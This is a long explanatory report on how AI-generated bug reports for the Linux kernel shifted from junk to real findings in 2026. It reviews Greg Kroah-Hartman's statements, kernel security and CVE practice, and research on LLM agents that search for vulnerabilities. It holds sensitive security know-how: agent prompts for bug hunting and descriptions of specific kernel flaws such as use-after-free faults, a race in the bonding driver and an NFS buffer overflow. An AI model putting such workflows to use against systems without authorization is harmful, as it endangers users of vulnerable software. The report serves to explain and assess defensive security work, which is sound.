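# AI-generated bug reports for the Linux kernel: Greg Kroah-Hartman's March 2026 account and the evidence for it

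## How a Linux kernel bug is reported, fixed and published

In March 2026 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the Linux kernel, said that AI-generated bug and security reports had changed within about a month from obvious junk to real findings. He also said that about two-thirds of the patches (proposed code changes) an AI model had written for him were right. "It is real," he wrote on 26 March, replying to a thread in which hanno (2026), who is experienced at finding vulnerabilities, had described the same change across open-source software.

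### The kernel and its maintainers

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls programs' access to the hardware, allocates memory and processor time, runs the disks and network connections, and keeps users' data separate. Linux is the kernel of Android phones and most of the world's servers, and anyone may read its source code or propose a change to it. Kroah-Hartman (2023), in *Linux Kernel Security Demystified*, put version 6.5 at 81,500 files and about 36.8 million lines, of which any one system uses perhaps 5 to 10 percent. A bug in the unused part doesn't harm that system, which is one reason kernel developers are reluctant to rank bugs by severity.

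The code also changes fast. Corbet (2025), in *Development statistics for the 6.15 kernel*, counted 14,612 changes by 2,068 developers in that release. Nobody could check all those changes alone, so the developers split the code into subsystems, such as networking, memory management and video devices. Most subsystems have a maintainer, who decides which changes enter that part of the kernel.

Only Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, can merge changes into the main version, known as the mainline. He selects very few himself. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, he directly chose 112 of the more than 9,500 patches in version 2.6.38, just over 1 percent. The rest came to him in batches from maintainers he trusts, many of whom had collected patches from others below them. Kernel developers call this the chain of trust.

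Few people see kernel bugs at as many stages as Kroah-Hartman, from the first email to the published fix. His speaker's biography for *LLMs and the kernel security process* (2026), a keynote at a networking conference, describes him as a Fellow at the Linux Foundation who is responsible for the stable releases and belongs to both the security team and the team that assigns public vulnerability numbers. It also says he maintains the code for USB, for terminals (TTY) and for the shared base that device drivers build on. He has been on the security team since it began in 2005. His account is still one developer's view, and he labels his slides as personal opinion that does not bind the Linux Foundation or any other kernel developer.

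### From a mailing list to the stable kernels

Kernel developers work by email. To fix a bug, a developer edits the code and sends the patch, with an explanation, to the relevant subsystem's mailing list, where other developers comment on it. A script included with the kernel lists the maintainers of the affected file. A maintainer who accepts the patch adds it to their own copy of the source code. The patch then goes into linux-next, which combines all the changes due for the next release for testing, and conflicts with other developers' work tend to show up there.

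Torvalds releases a new kernel version every two or three months. Each cycle starts with a "merge window" of about two weeks, when he accepts new features. For the next six to ten weeks he should receive only fixes, and he publishes a release candidate (rc) about once a week. A bug fix therefore does not need to wait for the next merge window. A small fix can move from the mailing list to the mainline quickly, but large or disputed changes can take years.

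Kroah-Hartman's main job begins after a release, when he maintains the stable kernels, which are released versions that continue to receive fixes. The kernel documentation's *Everything you ever wanted to know about Linux -stable releases* requires that a fix or its equivalent already be in the mainline. The patch must also be "obviously correct and tested", be no longer than 100 lines including the surrounding context, and either fix a real bug that bothers people or just add a device's identification number. Because of the mainline requirement, a patch that an AI model drafts for a stable kernel must first pass review by the mainline's reviewers.

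Each stable update adds one to the last part of the version number. Version 7.1.13, for example, was the thirteenth and last update to 7.1. In a September 2026 announcement relayed by the Greg K-H account on the kernel's social network, Kroah-Hartman declared the 7.1 series finished and told users to move to 7.2. The developers pick about one version a year as a long-term kernel, which they maintain for at least two years. There were already many fixes before AI tools added more. In 2023 Kroah-Hartman said that 6.1, then the newest long-term kernel, was receiving 36 changes a day.

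### One bug, two routes

Suppose a tester finds that some networking code keeps using a block of memory after releasing it, a fault called a use-after-free. It can crash the machine or, at worst, let an attacker put their own data in the released memory and take control of the kernel. What the tester should do next depends largely on who can trigger the fault.

If only the machine's administrator can trigger the bug, it is an ordinary bug, because the administrator controls the machine anyway. The tester writes to the maintainers and the public mailing list, preferably with a patch. The patch should carry a "Fixes:" tag, which names the earlier change that introduced the bug and helps the stable maintainers see which releases contain it. The kernel's developers want anyone to be able to read the exchange because, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* guide, a small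 closed group is more likely to overlook a legitimate use of the code and has fewer machines to test on.

If any ordinary user could exploit the same fault to become administrator, the tester should report it privately through the kernel security list, security@kernel.org. The address dates from March 2005. Two months earlier, a user had asked on the main kernel list how to report a vulnerability, complaining that some people wrote straight to Torvalds and published an attack if he did not answer quickly. The security team behind the address is a small group of developers who do not represent their employers. A developer whom the team calls in often enough joins the list. According to *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), the list is for urgent bugs that are easy to exploit on a correctly configured production system and that threaten many users. The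 tester should send the report to the maintainers of the affected code, and copy the security team if it is the tester's first report or if it is going to only one or two maintainers.

The kernel's threat model, a statement of which attackers and situations the kernel should withstand, determines which of the two routes a bug takes. Torvalds merged a written version, by the developer Willy Tarreau, only on 15 May 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/threat-model.rst* (2026). Under the Linux kernel documentation's *The Linux Kernel threat model*, a user without special privileges must not be able to read other users' protected data, alter the kernel's configuration or memory, or bring the machine down. A crash caused by mounting a maliciously crafted disk image falls outside the model and is an ordinary bug, because mounting a disk is a privileged act. The model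 also excludes faults that need a fake USB device and, in most configurations, attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. People who plug unfamiliar USB devices into their laptops might want a broader model, and Linux distributions (the packaged systems that most people install) have threat models of their own.

A bug report must include the exact kernel version, a description of the problem, the conditions under which it occurs and a reproducer, which is a small program or set of steps that triggers the bug. Maintainers use the reproducer to confirm that the bug exists and, later, that the fix has removed it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, an issue that nobody can reproduce is by definition not exploitable, and so not a security bug.

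The next step is triage, which means deciding whether a report is real, how serious it is and who should fix it. By the developers' account, most reports to the private list are ordinary bugs from people who did not know the threat model, and a significant share concern bugs that somebody has already fixed. The number of reports on the private list is therefore a poor measure of the number of security holes in the kernel. For confirmed security bugs, the team brings in the responsible developers, and together they write a fix.

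An embargo is a period in which the people who know about a vulnerability keep it secret while they prepare a fix. The kernel team counts this period from when a sound fix exists. The reporter or an affected company may then ask for a delay of up to 7 days, or exceptionally 14, but only for testing or the logistics of a large rollout. On linux-distros, a separate list where distributions coordinate their updates, the period starts with the first message whether or not anyone has a fix, so the kernel team advises reporters to stay off that list until the maintainers have accepted one. The team signs no confidentiality agreements and gives no company advance notice, and Kroah-Hartman regards every early-notice list as a leak.

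When the fix for the use-after-free reaches the mainline, it need not be labelled as a security fix. Torvalds argued in 2008 that labelling some fixes this way leads people to think the others matter less, when any of them might fix a vulnerability. The security team still follows that practice, as Kroah-Hartman confirmed in *Linux CVE assignment process*, a February 2026 post on his blog, Linux Kernel Monkey Log. In the same 2008 exchange, Torvalds said he liked to receive such bugs with the patch on the public list and the example attack in a private email. Pogorelec reports that the rules Torvalds merged in November 2026 handle bugs found with AI tools in much the same way.

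### What a kernel CVE means

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is a public identifier for a known vulnerability. Companies use these numbers to decide which updates to install, and journalists often count them. For years, outside organizations assigned the kernel's CVE numbers, and kernel developers thought they often did it badly. One of Kroah-Hartman's 2023 slides was titled "CVEs mean nothing for Linux". The kernel project took over assigning the numbers in February 2024.

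The kernel's CVE team assigns numbers generously. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* page, the kernel lies so deep in a system that almost any bug might help an attacker, and often nobody can tell whether it would when the bug is fixed. The page says the team assigns numbers to "any bugfix that they identify". Lee Jones, one of the team's three members at the time, calls that phrase misleading in *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned* (2024) and reads it as any fix that bears on security. Fixes for crashes, data leaks, lock-ups and use-after-free faults would qualify, but a repair to a broken LED driver would not.

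Jones also said that, for the first full release under the new system, he, Kroah-Hartman and Sasha Levin each read every patch that entered the stable kernel and voted on whether to assign it a CVE. A patch with three votes in favour got one, and a patch with two got a second review and a discussion. Between versions 6.7.1 and 6.8.9 the team assigned CVEs to 863 of 16,514 changes, about 5 percent, though some critics had feared that every patch would get one. By June 2024 the team had withdrawn 65 CVEs after objections.

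The team does not rate severity. Jones argues that a flaw no attacker can reach on one machine may be trivial to exploit on another, and that a harmless-looking one can serve as a step in a longer attack. A kernel CVE therefore means that the team judged a fix could matter for security on some system, and does not prove that the flaw is serious. The team normally assigns a CVE only once a fix is in a stable kernel, unless someone asks for a number earlier. A rise in CVEs can mean that developers fixed more bugs, that they found more, or that the team applied its test more broadly. The policy explains much of the kernel's high rank among issuers of CVEs, which a Kroah-Hartman post quoted in LWN's *Kroah-Hartman* put at third in 2024 and first in 2025.

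### Static analysis and fuzzing

Automatic tools were finding kernel bugs long before language models could. Static analysis tools search source code for known kinds of fault without running it. To find the use-after-free, an analyser would follow each path through the code, note where the program releases the block of memory, and warn if any later step on that path uses it again. Because the code does not have to run, such a tool can check code for hardware that the tester does not own. Its weakness is that it produces false positives, which are reports of bugs that do not exist. The analyser may warn about a path that a check in a distant function makes impossible, and a person then has to work that out by hand.

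Fuzzing means running code on many random or half-random inputs and watching for failures. A kernel fuzzer issues long, odd sequences of the requests that programs make to the kernel, usually on a test kernel with extra checks that catch misuse of memory as it happens. If a sequence triggers the use-after-free, the fuzzer has a record of the failure and often a reproducer too, so there is much less doubt that the fault is real. But a fuzzer finds bugs only in code it manages to run, so a fault that needs a rare device or an exact series of steps can stay hidden for years.

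Fuzzers and static analysis tools both brought waves of reports when they were new, and Kroah-Hartman counts language models as another such wave. His 2026 slides for *LLMs and the kernel security process* list the two older kinds of tool under the heading "We've been here before". *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités* (Samuel, 2026), a listener's notes on a talk Kroah-Hartman gave that August, records the same argument: a new tool finds many bugs at first, developers fix them, and no disaster follows. When a reader of hanno's thread asked Kroah-Hartman in March whether the older tools would have caught the bugs that language models were finding, he guessed not, because no tool that he knew of had found them yet.

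## What Kroah-Hartman said in March 2026, and what he had said before

For most of 2025, Kroah-Hartman had a low opinion of AI bug reports and said so publicly several times. Those remarks are a useful baseline because he wrote them before he had any change to explain.

### Complaints about false reports in 2025

In July 2025 he posted a mock accident counter on the kernel's social network. The counter showed 0 days since an "AI found security bug" had turned out to be totally false because the tool could not parse C, the language most of the kernel is written in. He was seeing several such reports a week. He asked why people expected a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text and code, to do better than a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. He also complained that the senders had not tested whether their proposed changes did anything.

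The post dates from 15 July 2025, according to the timestamp encoded in its identifier. One reader replied with a link to a slide from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl. Stenberg's post dates from the same day, also according to its identifier.

Other readers wondered why anyone would send such reports, and one guessed that people wanted a kernel contribution for their résumés. Kroah-Hartman answered that there were easier ways to get one. The kernel team was assigning 13 CVEs a day, so anyone who fixed a real bug could easily get a CVE. A newcomer could also send a patch to the staging directory, which holds driver code that does not yet meet the kernel's usual standard. More than ten patches from new submitters had gone in the day before.

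Three weeks later Corbet (2025) wrote that the kernel community seemed relatively insulated from AI development tools. Developers were arguing that summer about AI-written patches. The argument had started with a June conference talk by Sasha Levin, Kroah-Hartman's colleague on the CVE team, who had used an LLM to generate a kernel patch. Kroah-Hartman's narrower complaint in July was that people were sending in claims they had not checked.

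He reset the counter on 21 November 2025, again going by the post's identifier. This time he was counting hallucinated reports to the kernel security team, in which an AI tool had made up the fault. He put them at about one a week and thought that probably wasn't bad compared with other projects. In the same post he acknowledged a real security bug that people had recently found with an "ai tool". They had verified the bug before reporting it and had supplied a patch. *Quote of the week* (2025), on the Linux developer news site LWN, reprinted the complaint but left out the mention of the real bug.

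The two posts don't show that false reports became rarer between July and November, because both counts are rough and the July one covered reports about Linux in general. The real bug in the November post is more important, because it is a verified AI find, with a fix, from about three months before the switch that Kroah-Hartman later described. A developer on another project replied that a batch of reports there had looked AI-made and turned out to be real. The reports included working reproducers, though the bugs fell outside that project's normal security boundary.

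Kroah-Hartman was still wary on 20 December. A user had asked the kernel security team and the public oss-security mailing list to check three entries in the kernel's bug tracker. In his reply, *Re: A couple of security issues?* (2025), he told the user to send them to the maintainers of the affected code as normal bug reports. He added that they looked AI-generated and "could be a lie", but he did not point to an error in any of them.

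### Two interviews and a reply

Kroah-Hartman's account of the change comes mainly from two interviews published during or just after the week of KubeCon + CloudNativeCon Europe, a conference about software for running services in data centres. The conference took place in Amsterdam from 23 to 26 March 2026, according to Linux Foundation Europe's *Newsroom*.

The technology news site The Register published one of them, by Steven J. Vaughan-Nichols, on 26 March. A forum post on BSD Cafe (2026) gives the headline as "Linux kernel czar says AI bug reports aren't slop anymore". Kroah-Hartman told Vaughan-Nichols that the AI slop of earlier months had been obviously wrong or of low quality, and that the security team had found it more funny than worrying. Willison (2026), a software developer who collects quotations on his blog, quotes him as saying next, "Something happened a month ago, and the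 world switched." Kroah-Hartman said that the reports were now good and real, and that all open-source projects were getting them.

He gave the other interview on video to theCUBE (2026), a technology broadcaster, alongside Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). He gave much the same account there, saying that the kernel had been getting slop that was plainly a joke, then "something switched a month ago", and now the AI-generated reports were real. The published transcript contains the phrase "AI generated and health reports", in which "health" is probably a mistake for "helped". SiliconANGLE's *AI-generated bug reports are turning into a nightmare for open-source maintainers* (2026) changed the phrase to "AI-generated health reports".

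Robinson was there to talk about a new OpenSSF programme, backed by Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, that would give maintainers AI tools, credits to pay for running them, and help with sorting incoming reports. The programme makes sense only if maintainers have more real reports than they can deal with, so both men had a reason to describe the problem strongly. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation also sponsored the segment, though SiliconANGLE states that sponsors had no editorial control. But Kroah-Hartman said in the same interview that the kernel could cope, which weakens the case for funding. He also repeated the main claim on his own account, with no interviewer present.

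He did that in reply to Hanno Böck, who posts as hanno. Böck had opened his thread by admitting he was probably biased towards stories about AI failing. Kroah-Hartman's reply linked to the Register interview, which he said was published "today". The interview is dated 26 March and the reply's identifier encodes 27 March, so he posted the reply on one of those days.

### What he claimed

Kroah-Hartman told The Register that the change had reached "All open source projects", but on theCUBE he spoke only of the maintainers of core infrastructure projects he had talked to. The narrower claim is closer to what he could know. According to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs* (2026), which summarizes the Register interview, the security teams of the major projects talk informally and often, and he said that all of them were seeing the same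 shift. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the kernel was a special case, but it is weaker evidence of when the shift began, because people who compare notes regularly tend to settle on a shared account of the timing.

On theCUBE, Kroah-Hartman called the bugs that the tools were finding low-hanging fruit. His example was Anthropic's announcement that it had found 500 bugs, including some in the Firefox browser and in Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript files. He described these as "easy, simple, tiny things", the kind of mistake that a tool can find by looking elsewhere for the pattern of a bug that has already been fixed. He was talking about the size of the mistakes, though, and the harm can be much larger, since one misplaced line is enough to cause a use-after-free.

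Kroah-Hartman called the workload an "onslaught" but said that the kernel had enough people to share it. He was more worried about the many smaller projects, and he expected the new funding to help their maintainers. Robinson was worried about the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which obliges manufacturers to manage the vulnerabilities in their products, with heavy financial penalties. Robinson imagined a thousand companies each using AI to write a slightly different patch for the same bug. "I would love to have that problem," Kroah-Hartman replied. He agreed with Robinson that some of the bugs in AI reports had already been fixed, since a model learns from a snapshot of the code.

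Later statements cast doubt on the claim that the kernel could handle the load. In May, Torvalds described the private security list as "almost entirely unmanageable" in a release announcement quoted by Slashdot. In the abstract for a July keynote, Kroah-Hartman wrote that the networking developers were taking the brunt of a "flood" of supposed security reports. By August, his slides listed funding for a full-time developer to help with the security list. In September, he posted from the Greg K-H account that his to-do mailbox held 4,807 messages. Of these, 1,732 concerned USB and had arrived in the past few weeks, although he did not say how many came from AI tools. By his own dating, he had seen about a month of real reports when he spoke in March, and he seems to have underestimated how far the numbers would rise.

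He told The Register that he had no explanation for the change ("I honestly don't know"). PC Gamer's *Linux kernel maintainer says AI has suddenly become useful for devs* has the fullest version of his answer, in which he wondered whether many tools had improved, whether people had simply started looking, or whether someone had worked out a better method. If many more people had begun to run the same tools, the kernel could have received many more real reports without any improvement in the tools.

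### The keynote and the two-thirds figure

Kroah-Hartman's remarks about AI did not come from his KubeCon keynote. cotalks.dev's *KubeCon + CloudNativeCon Europe 2026* (2026), a list of 55 videos from the conference, includes one talk by him, "The CRA and What it Means for Open Source Communities". He had also spoken about the CRA at the Kernel Recipes conference in September 2025. That talk, *The CRA and what it means for us* (Greg KH, 2025), updated an earlier version and drew on his work in an expert group on the law.

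The claim that two-thirds of the patches were correct comes from the Register interview. Kroah-Hartman said there that he had given the AI model "a really stupid prompt" and it had returned 60 problems with a fix for each. PC Gamer and Slashdot repeat the two-thirds figure, but they took it from the same interview, so they are not independent evidence. Kroah-Hartman did not mention the experiment on theCUBE.

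His later talks don't seem to have mentioned the 60 patches either. In his slides for a keynote to the Fintech Open Source Foundation, *Linux in the Land of LLMs*, Kroah-Hartman (2026) called LLMs "good enough" and described both the bug reports and the fixes as real, but gave no success rate. He used the same title for a keynote in Korea on 11 August 2026. On a slide headed "The bots lie", he wrote that the "best" models are wrong a quarter of the time. Samuel, who wrote up that talk, noted a false-positive rate of between a quarter and a third. Kroah-Hartman may have mentioned the 60 patches aloud at one of these events, but neither the slides nor Samuel's notes contain them.

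The August and March figures measure different things, although the August one looks like the March one reversed, since a third wrong leaves two-thirds right. Samuel's range is for false positives, where the model reports a bug that does not exist. Kroah-Hartman was counting bad fixes, mostly for real bugs, since he said in March that even the wrong third of the patches had pointed to "a relatively real problem". The August figure is therefore not a second measurement of the March one, and combining the two would be a mistake.

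### A sudden change or a gradual one

A month before the interviews was late February 2026, but Kroah-Hartman was speaking conversationally and giving a round figure, so he could have meant any time from mid-February to early March. Other people who saw these reports arrive gave earlier dates.

| Observer | Where | What changed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A systemd developer, in hanno's thread | systemd | Quality of AI reports | Late 2025 |
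| Willy Tarreau, quoted by Willison | Kernel security list | Number of reports | Since the start of 2026 |
| hanno | Open source generally | First real reports, as single cases | Early 2026 |
| hanno | Open source generally | Number of real reports | "Very" recently, as of late March |
| Kroah-Hartman, on theCUBE | Kernel and other core projects | Reports went from slop to real | About late February 2026 |

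Much of the disagreement disappears when we match each date to what the person was describing. Most likely, the tools improved gradually through 2025, and the number of real reports reaching the kernel then rose steeply in the first months of 2026. Kroah-Hartman's "month" is probably the time since good reports became too common to dismiss as a joke.

Tarreau is the best person to check Kroah-Hartman's account against, because both men read the kernel security list. In a comment on LWN (2026) on 31 March, Tarreau wrote that the list had been receiving far more reports since the beginning of the year, and that most were "now" correct, so many that the team had brought in more maintainers to help. He dated the increase in numbers to January but gave no date for the improvement in quality. The two accounts can both be right if reports multiplied from January and the correct ones outnumbered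 the junk by late February. They match less well on 2025, when Tarreau's figures imply several slop reports a week over the year, while Kroah-Hartman counted one a week in November. Neither man was working from a published log, so their dates could easily be off by a few weeks.

The systemd developer's date is for a different project, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux systems, which could easily have attracted good reports before the kernel did. But if tools could produce good reports about systemd in late 2025, they could probably do so for at least some kernel code. Kroah-Hartman had already credited a tool in November with finding a real kernel security bug, which is direct evidence that they could. His statement that the world switched is therefore hard to take literally as a description of the technology.

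LLMs had a weaker form of this ability even earlier. LWN's *Weekly Edition for April 16, 2026* (2026) starts its account of the "flood of useful security reports" in 2024, when Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for vulnerabilities, tested LLMs on small benchmark problems. The models could identify real faults, but only with a good deal of structure and guidance from the researchers. The next event in LWN's account is a report that Anthropic published in February 2026, close to Kroah-Hartman's date.

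Böck's thread shows how someone can suddenly notice a gradual change. He had been hearing of real AI finds since early 2026 and at first discounted them. He reasoned that a company with enough money and a team of experts could find plenty of bugs in Firefox by any method, so a few successes proved little. He changed his mind when the reports began "showing up everywhere". Something similar may have happened on the kernel list. In December Kroah-Hartman was warning people off reports because they looked AI-generated, and a maintainer with that habit is likely to miss some of the first good ones.

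Such a change also looks abrupt because two gradual increases multiply. The number of real reports is the total number of reports times the share that are correct, so if both the total and the share triple over a few months, maintainers receive nine times as many real reports.

TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) describes a graph of CVEs by kernel release that Kroah-Hartman shared in September 2026. Unlike his account, the graph does not depend on anyone's memory of the reports. The count stays at about 500 per release up to version 6.19 and rises from 7.0, which came out in April 2026. This supports a real change early in the year. The graph is too coarse to show whether the change came in January or late February, because each release covers about two months of work and the CVEs come only after the fixes.

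## How language models find kernel bugs

Anyone with access to a recent model can use it to look for kernel bugs with a few lines of script. Kroah-Hartman showed one such command on a slide in August 2026. It tells the model that it is playing in a "CTF" (capture the flag, a contest in which players break into deliberately weak software) and to find a vulnerability and write the most serious one to a file. Its wording is similar to that of a script in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, a write-up of a 2026 conference talk by Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic. Carlini had used a script of this kind on the kernel's source code, one file at a time.

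### From source code to a report

A language model only produces text, so to search a program it needs an agent, software that runs the commands the model writes, such as opening a file or compiling a test, and returns the output. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They put the source code and a running copy of the program in a container, a sealed environment with no internet connection. They then start Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, with a one-paragraph prompt that is essentially a request to find a security vulnerability. The model reads some code, follows function calls into other files and identifies a possible bug. It runs the program to check, adds debugging output where the result is unclear, and tries again. Each run ends with either a statement that there is no bug or a report that includes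 a reproducer.

The first difficulty is that the kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and models get worse at finding a fault as the amount of text around it grows. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, measured this in May 2025 on ksmbd, a file server that runs inside the kernel. He had already found a use-after-free there by hand, and *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) describes how he tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could find it too. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code containing the bug, a short description of ksmbd and its threat model, and an instruction to look for use-after-free bugs. He used no agent, so o3 could not open another file or run anything.

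In 100 runs, o3 found the bug 8 times, reported no bug 66 times and produced 28 false alarms. Heelan does not explain why these figures add up to 102. When he gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code instead, it found the bug once in 100 runs.

Carlini handled the kernel's size by going through it file by file, adding a hint each time to look at the current file. The hint also stops hundreds of runs from returning the same bug. In the later work at Anthropic, a model first scores every file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that handles raw data from the internet gets a 5. The agents start with the files that scored 5.

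Next, the model has to propose a fault, and most proposals can be wrong, as Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) found when they searched Windows drivers in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*. Some of the false proposals overlooked a check inside a function that the suspect code called, a weakness that static analysis shares. The prompt may add to the problem. Giving a model a contest puzzle implies that there is a bug to find, and Kroah-Hartman warns on another slide that models "want to please you". Heelan instead told o3 to prefer no report to a false one, but he had no idea whether it helped.

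Running the code removes many of these errors. The agent can start the same kind of test kernel that fuzzers use, and an alarm from its memory checks is strong evidence: Carlini and colleagues sent 112 bugs of this type to the developers of the Firefox browser, who confirmed all of them. But the method works less well for some kinds of bug:

- A race condition is a fault that appears only when two parts of the kernel run in an unlucky order. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), agents tried to reproduce 100 known kernel vulnerabilities and succeeded with more than half, but race conditions and bugs that depend on when the kernel releases memory remained especially hard. These agents were working on bugs that developers had already fixed, so a new one should be harder still.
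- A logic bug breaks a rule without misusing memory, for instance by letting one user read another's files. It sets off no alarm, and Carlini and colleagues concede that they can't check such reports nearly as reliably.
- A reproducer can work and still prove nothing about security. Bajaj and colleagues had agents test more than 200 reported faults in web applications and still got many false positives. One attack, for example, needed access that only the company's own developers had. The kernel equivalent is a crash that only the administrator can cause.

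The last step is to check the report, though a reporter can skip this. Carlini and colleagues give the report to a second agent and ask whether the bug is real and interesting, and human contractors then review the serious ones. Checking takes a lot of time. Carlini said in his talk that he had several hundred kernel crashes he had not reported, because he had not validated them and would not send the maintainers "potential slop".

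### One fixed bug and its unfixed copies

Kroah-Hartman attributes the models' success to pattern matching. On theCUBE in March, he used the term to mean searching for unfixed copies of a fixed bug. In his August slides, he wrote more bluntly that models "only are pattern matchers". Samuel, in notes on the August talk, recorded the idea as pattern matching on steroids.

For example, suppose a kernel function called get_buffer() reserves memory and returns a null pointer (an address that points nowhere) if none is left. An audio driver uses the result without checking it, so the machine crashes when memory runs out. A developer fixes the bug by adding two lines that return an error if the pointer is null. A model can turn that patch into a rule, "check the result of get_buffer() before using it", and check whether every other call to get_buffer() in the kernel follows it.

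Suppose an agent finds 40 calls that allocate memory, and 36 have an obvious check for failure. Of the other four, a network driver and a camera driver lack a check. A USB driver passes the pointer to a helper function that checks it, and a printer driver reserves its memory in advance, so its call can't fail. A model that looks only at the lines around each call will report four bugs, two of them false. If the agent makes the calls fail on purpose in a test kernel, the network driver crashes and the USB driver doesn't. The agent needs the camera, or a realistic simulation of it, to test the camera driver the same way.

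In *One Bug, Hundreds Behind*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) searched the Linux kernel for repeats of a bug fixed in 2016. The code had called create_singlethread_workqueue, which sets up a queue for background work, without checking for the null pointer it returns on failure. Developers had fixed the same omission in 16 places over the years. An ordinary analysis program listed 197 remaining pieces of code that used the function. A language model flagged 10 of them, and the researchers judged 4 of those to be real violations.

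The researchers then repeated the process with 135 rules and got 22,568 possible violations. They judged 246 of a sample of 400 to be valid, or about 62 percent, though a kernel maintainer might have accepted fewer. If the sample is typical, the kernel contained nearly 14,000 such mistakes, but many would be memory leaks or other faults of little use to an attacker.

*TyPatch* (Wang, Li and Li, 2026) uses language models only to write rules from old bug fixes and leaves the search to a static analyser. Rules from 100 fixes led to 559 distinct bugs in Linux 6.16, and kernel developers have confirmed 121 of them. One fix added a check after a high-speed networking driver copied a packet, and the rule based on it led to a cellular modem driver that lacked the same check.

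Across the three models tested, the rules produced 14,159 reports, but only about 8 percent were correct. Some patches didn't fit the method because understanding them required reasoning about sizes and limits. Race conditions were also a poor fit. In a separate comparison, one rule that reduced a race condition to a simple sequence of steps generated 1,753 reports by itself.

Both projects used old fixes to find many bugs that nobody had noticed, which supports the practical part of Kroah-Hartman's explanation. They can't show that models find bugs only in this way, because the researchers designed both systems to work from old fixes.

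### What the older tools miss

Static analysers could already find the camera driver's unchecked null pointer without a language model, but only if someone wrote a rule for get_buffer(), and most kernel functions never get one. Language models make it possible to write these rules with little effort. A fuzzer can find the same bug only if it has the right hardware and memory runs short at the right moment. When a fuzzer does hit one copy of a repeated mistake, developers tend to fix that copy and leave the others, as Wu and colleagues found in the kernel's history.

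Some bugs are hard for a fuzzer to find even when it can run all the code involved. Bajaj and colleagues found one in the kernel's bonding driver, which combines several network connections into one. When the driver sends a packet over every connection, it uses the original for the last connection and copies for the others. If somebody adds a connection at the wrong moment, the driver treats two connections as the last and uses the original packet after releasing it.

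The bug lasted from January 2022 to March 2026, although Google's syzkaller fuzzer had been testing the kernel continuously since 2016. Fuzzers of this type favour inputs that reach new code. The fuzzer had already reached both pieces of code involved in this bug, and only the timing was new, so that preference did not steer it towards the bug.

An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 identified the related functions in the sending and configuration code and directed the fuzzer to focus on them. The fuzzer then triggered a crash, but didn't produce a reliable reproducer. The agent proposed that a race condition was the cause. After many failed attempts over several hours, it wrote a program that confirmed the race, which a one-line change fixed.

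The fuzzer therefore triggered the fault, while the model directed its search and explained the result. Bajaj and colleagues report about 200 different kernel crashes from methods like this, with more than 20 CVEs so far. The crash count excludes ideas that failed, so it can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate to compare with Heelan's.

### Finds that do not copy an earlier fix

Carlini chose his main example to show that the model did more than look for common patterns. It is a bug in the kernel's server for NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. The server keeps a copy of certain replies in a 112-byte buffer. When one computer holds a lock on a file and another asks for the lock, the server's refusal includes the name of the lock's owner and can reach 1,056 bytes. The server writes all of it into the buffer. The bug dates from 2003. To see it, a reader has to follow the exchanges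 between the server and two other computers.

In a forum thread that shares the write-up's title, *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, a commenter thought the write-up made the find sound too clever. The developer had originally noted that the buffer was big enough for the messages it then had to hold and that lock messages would come later, which nearly predicts the mistake. The commenter agreed that almost nobody would find the bug with a fuzzer today. This assessment seems fair, because writing a long message into a short buffer is one of the oldest mistakes in C, but the hard part was connecting the buffer to a message that only an unusual exchange produces.

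Heelan's test is stronger evidence against the word "only". In one of the runs with 12,000 lines, o3 reported a use-after-free that he didn't know about. ksmbd lets two connections share one login session. If one connection logs off, the server frees the user's record while the other connection may still be using it. As one reader objected, the new bug closely resembles the one Heelan was testing for, since both involve freeing the same record. But Heelan had not told o3 about the first bug or shown it a fix.

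Some of o3's other reports also identified a flaw in Heelan's proposed fix for the first bug. He had planned to clear the pointer straight after releasing the record, but a second connection could still use the pointer in the short gap between the two steps. It is hard to describe finding this flaw as applying a known fix in a new place. However, Heelan put the ratio of useful results to noise at about 1 to 50.

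Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found a flaw called Copy Fail with the company's AI tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel*. He reported it to the kernel security team on 23 March 2026, three days before the Register interview appeared. The flaw had been in the kernel since 2017. Xint, the Theori brand that sells the tool, credits Lee with the starting idea. He had noticed that the kernel can pass its in-memory copies of files to its encryption code, and he suspected that few people had looked for bugs there. The tool then searched the whole encryption subsystem in about an hour, guided by Lee's idea rather than by the pattern of an earlier fix.

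The ksmbd and Copy Fail finds don't fit the pattern explanation if "pattern" means a resemblance to a bug that someone has already fixed. They do fit if it means any familiar type of mistake, but so does most of what human experts find, so the explanation would no longer be specific to models. The narrower meaning is still a good explanation for the number of reports, because the kernel is full of repeated small mistakes, which were mainly what Kroah-Hartman was talking about in March.

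### The case of 200 targets

Kroah-Hartman's August slides include a case study by an unnamed person who analysed 200 targets in three days, with 11 sessions running at once, and paid $10,000 to use the model. This produced 108 findings, which the slide describes as verified and critical. The average was $50 and about four hours of running time per target, and $93 per finding.

The price is believable. Carlini and colleagues ran their agent a thousand times on OpenBSD, another operating system, for less than $20,000 and got several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

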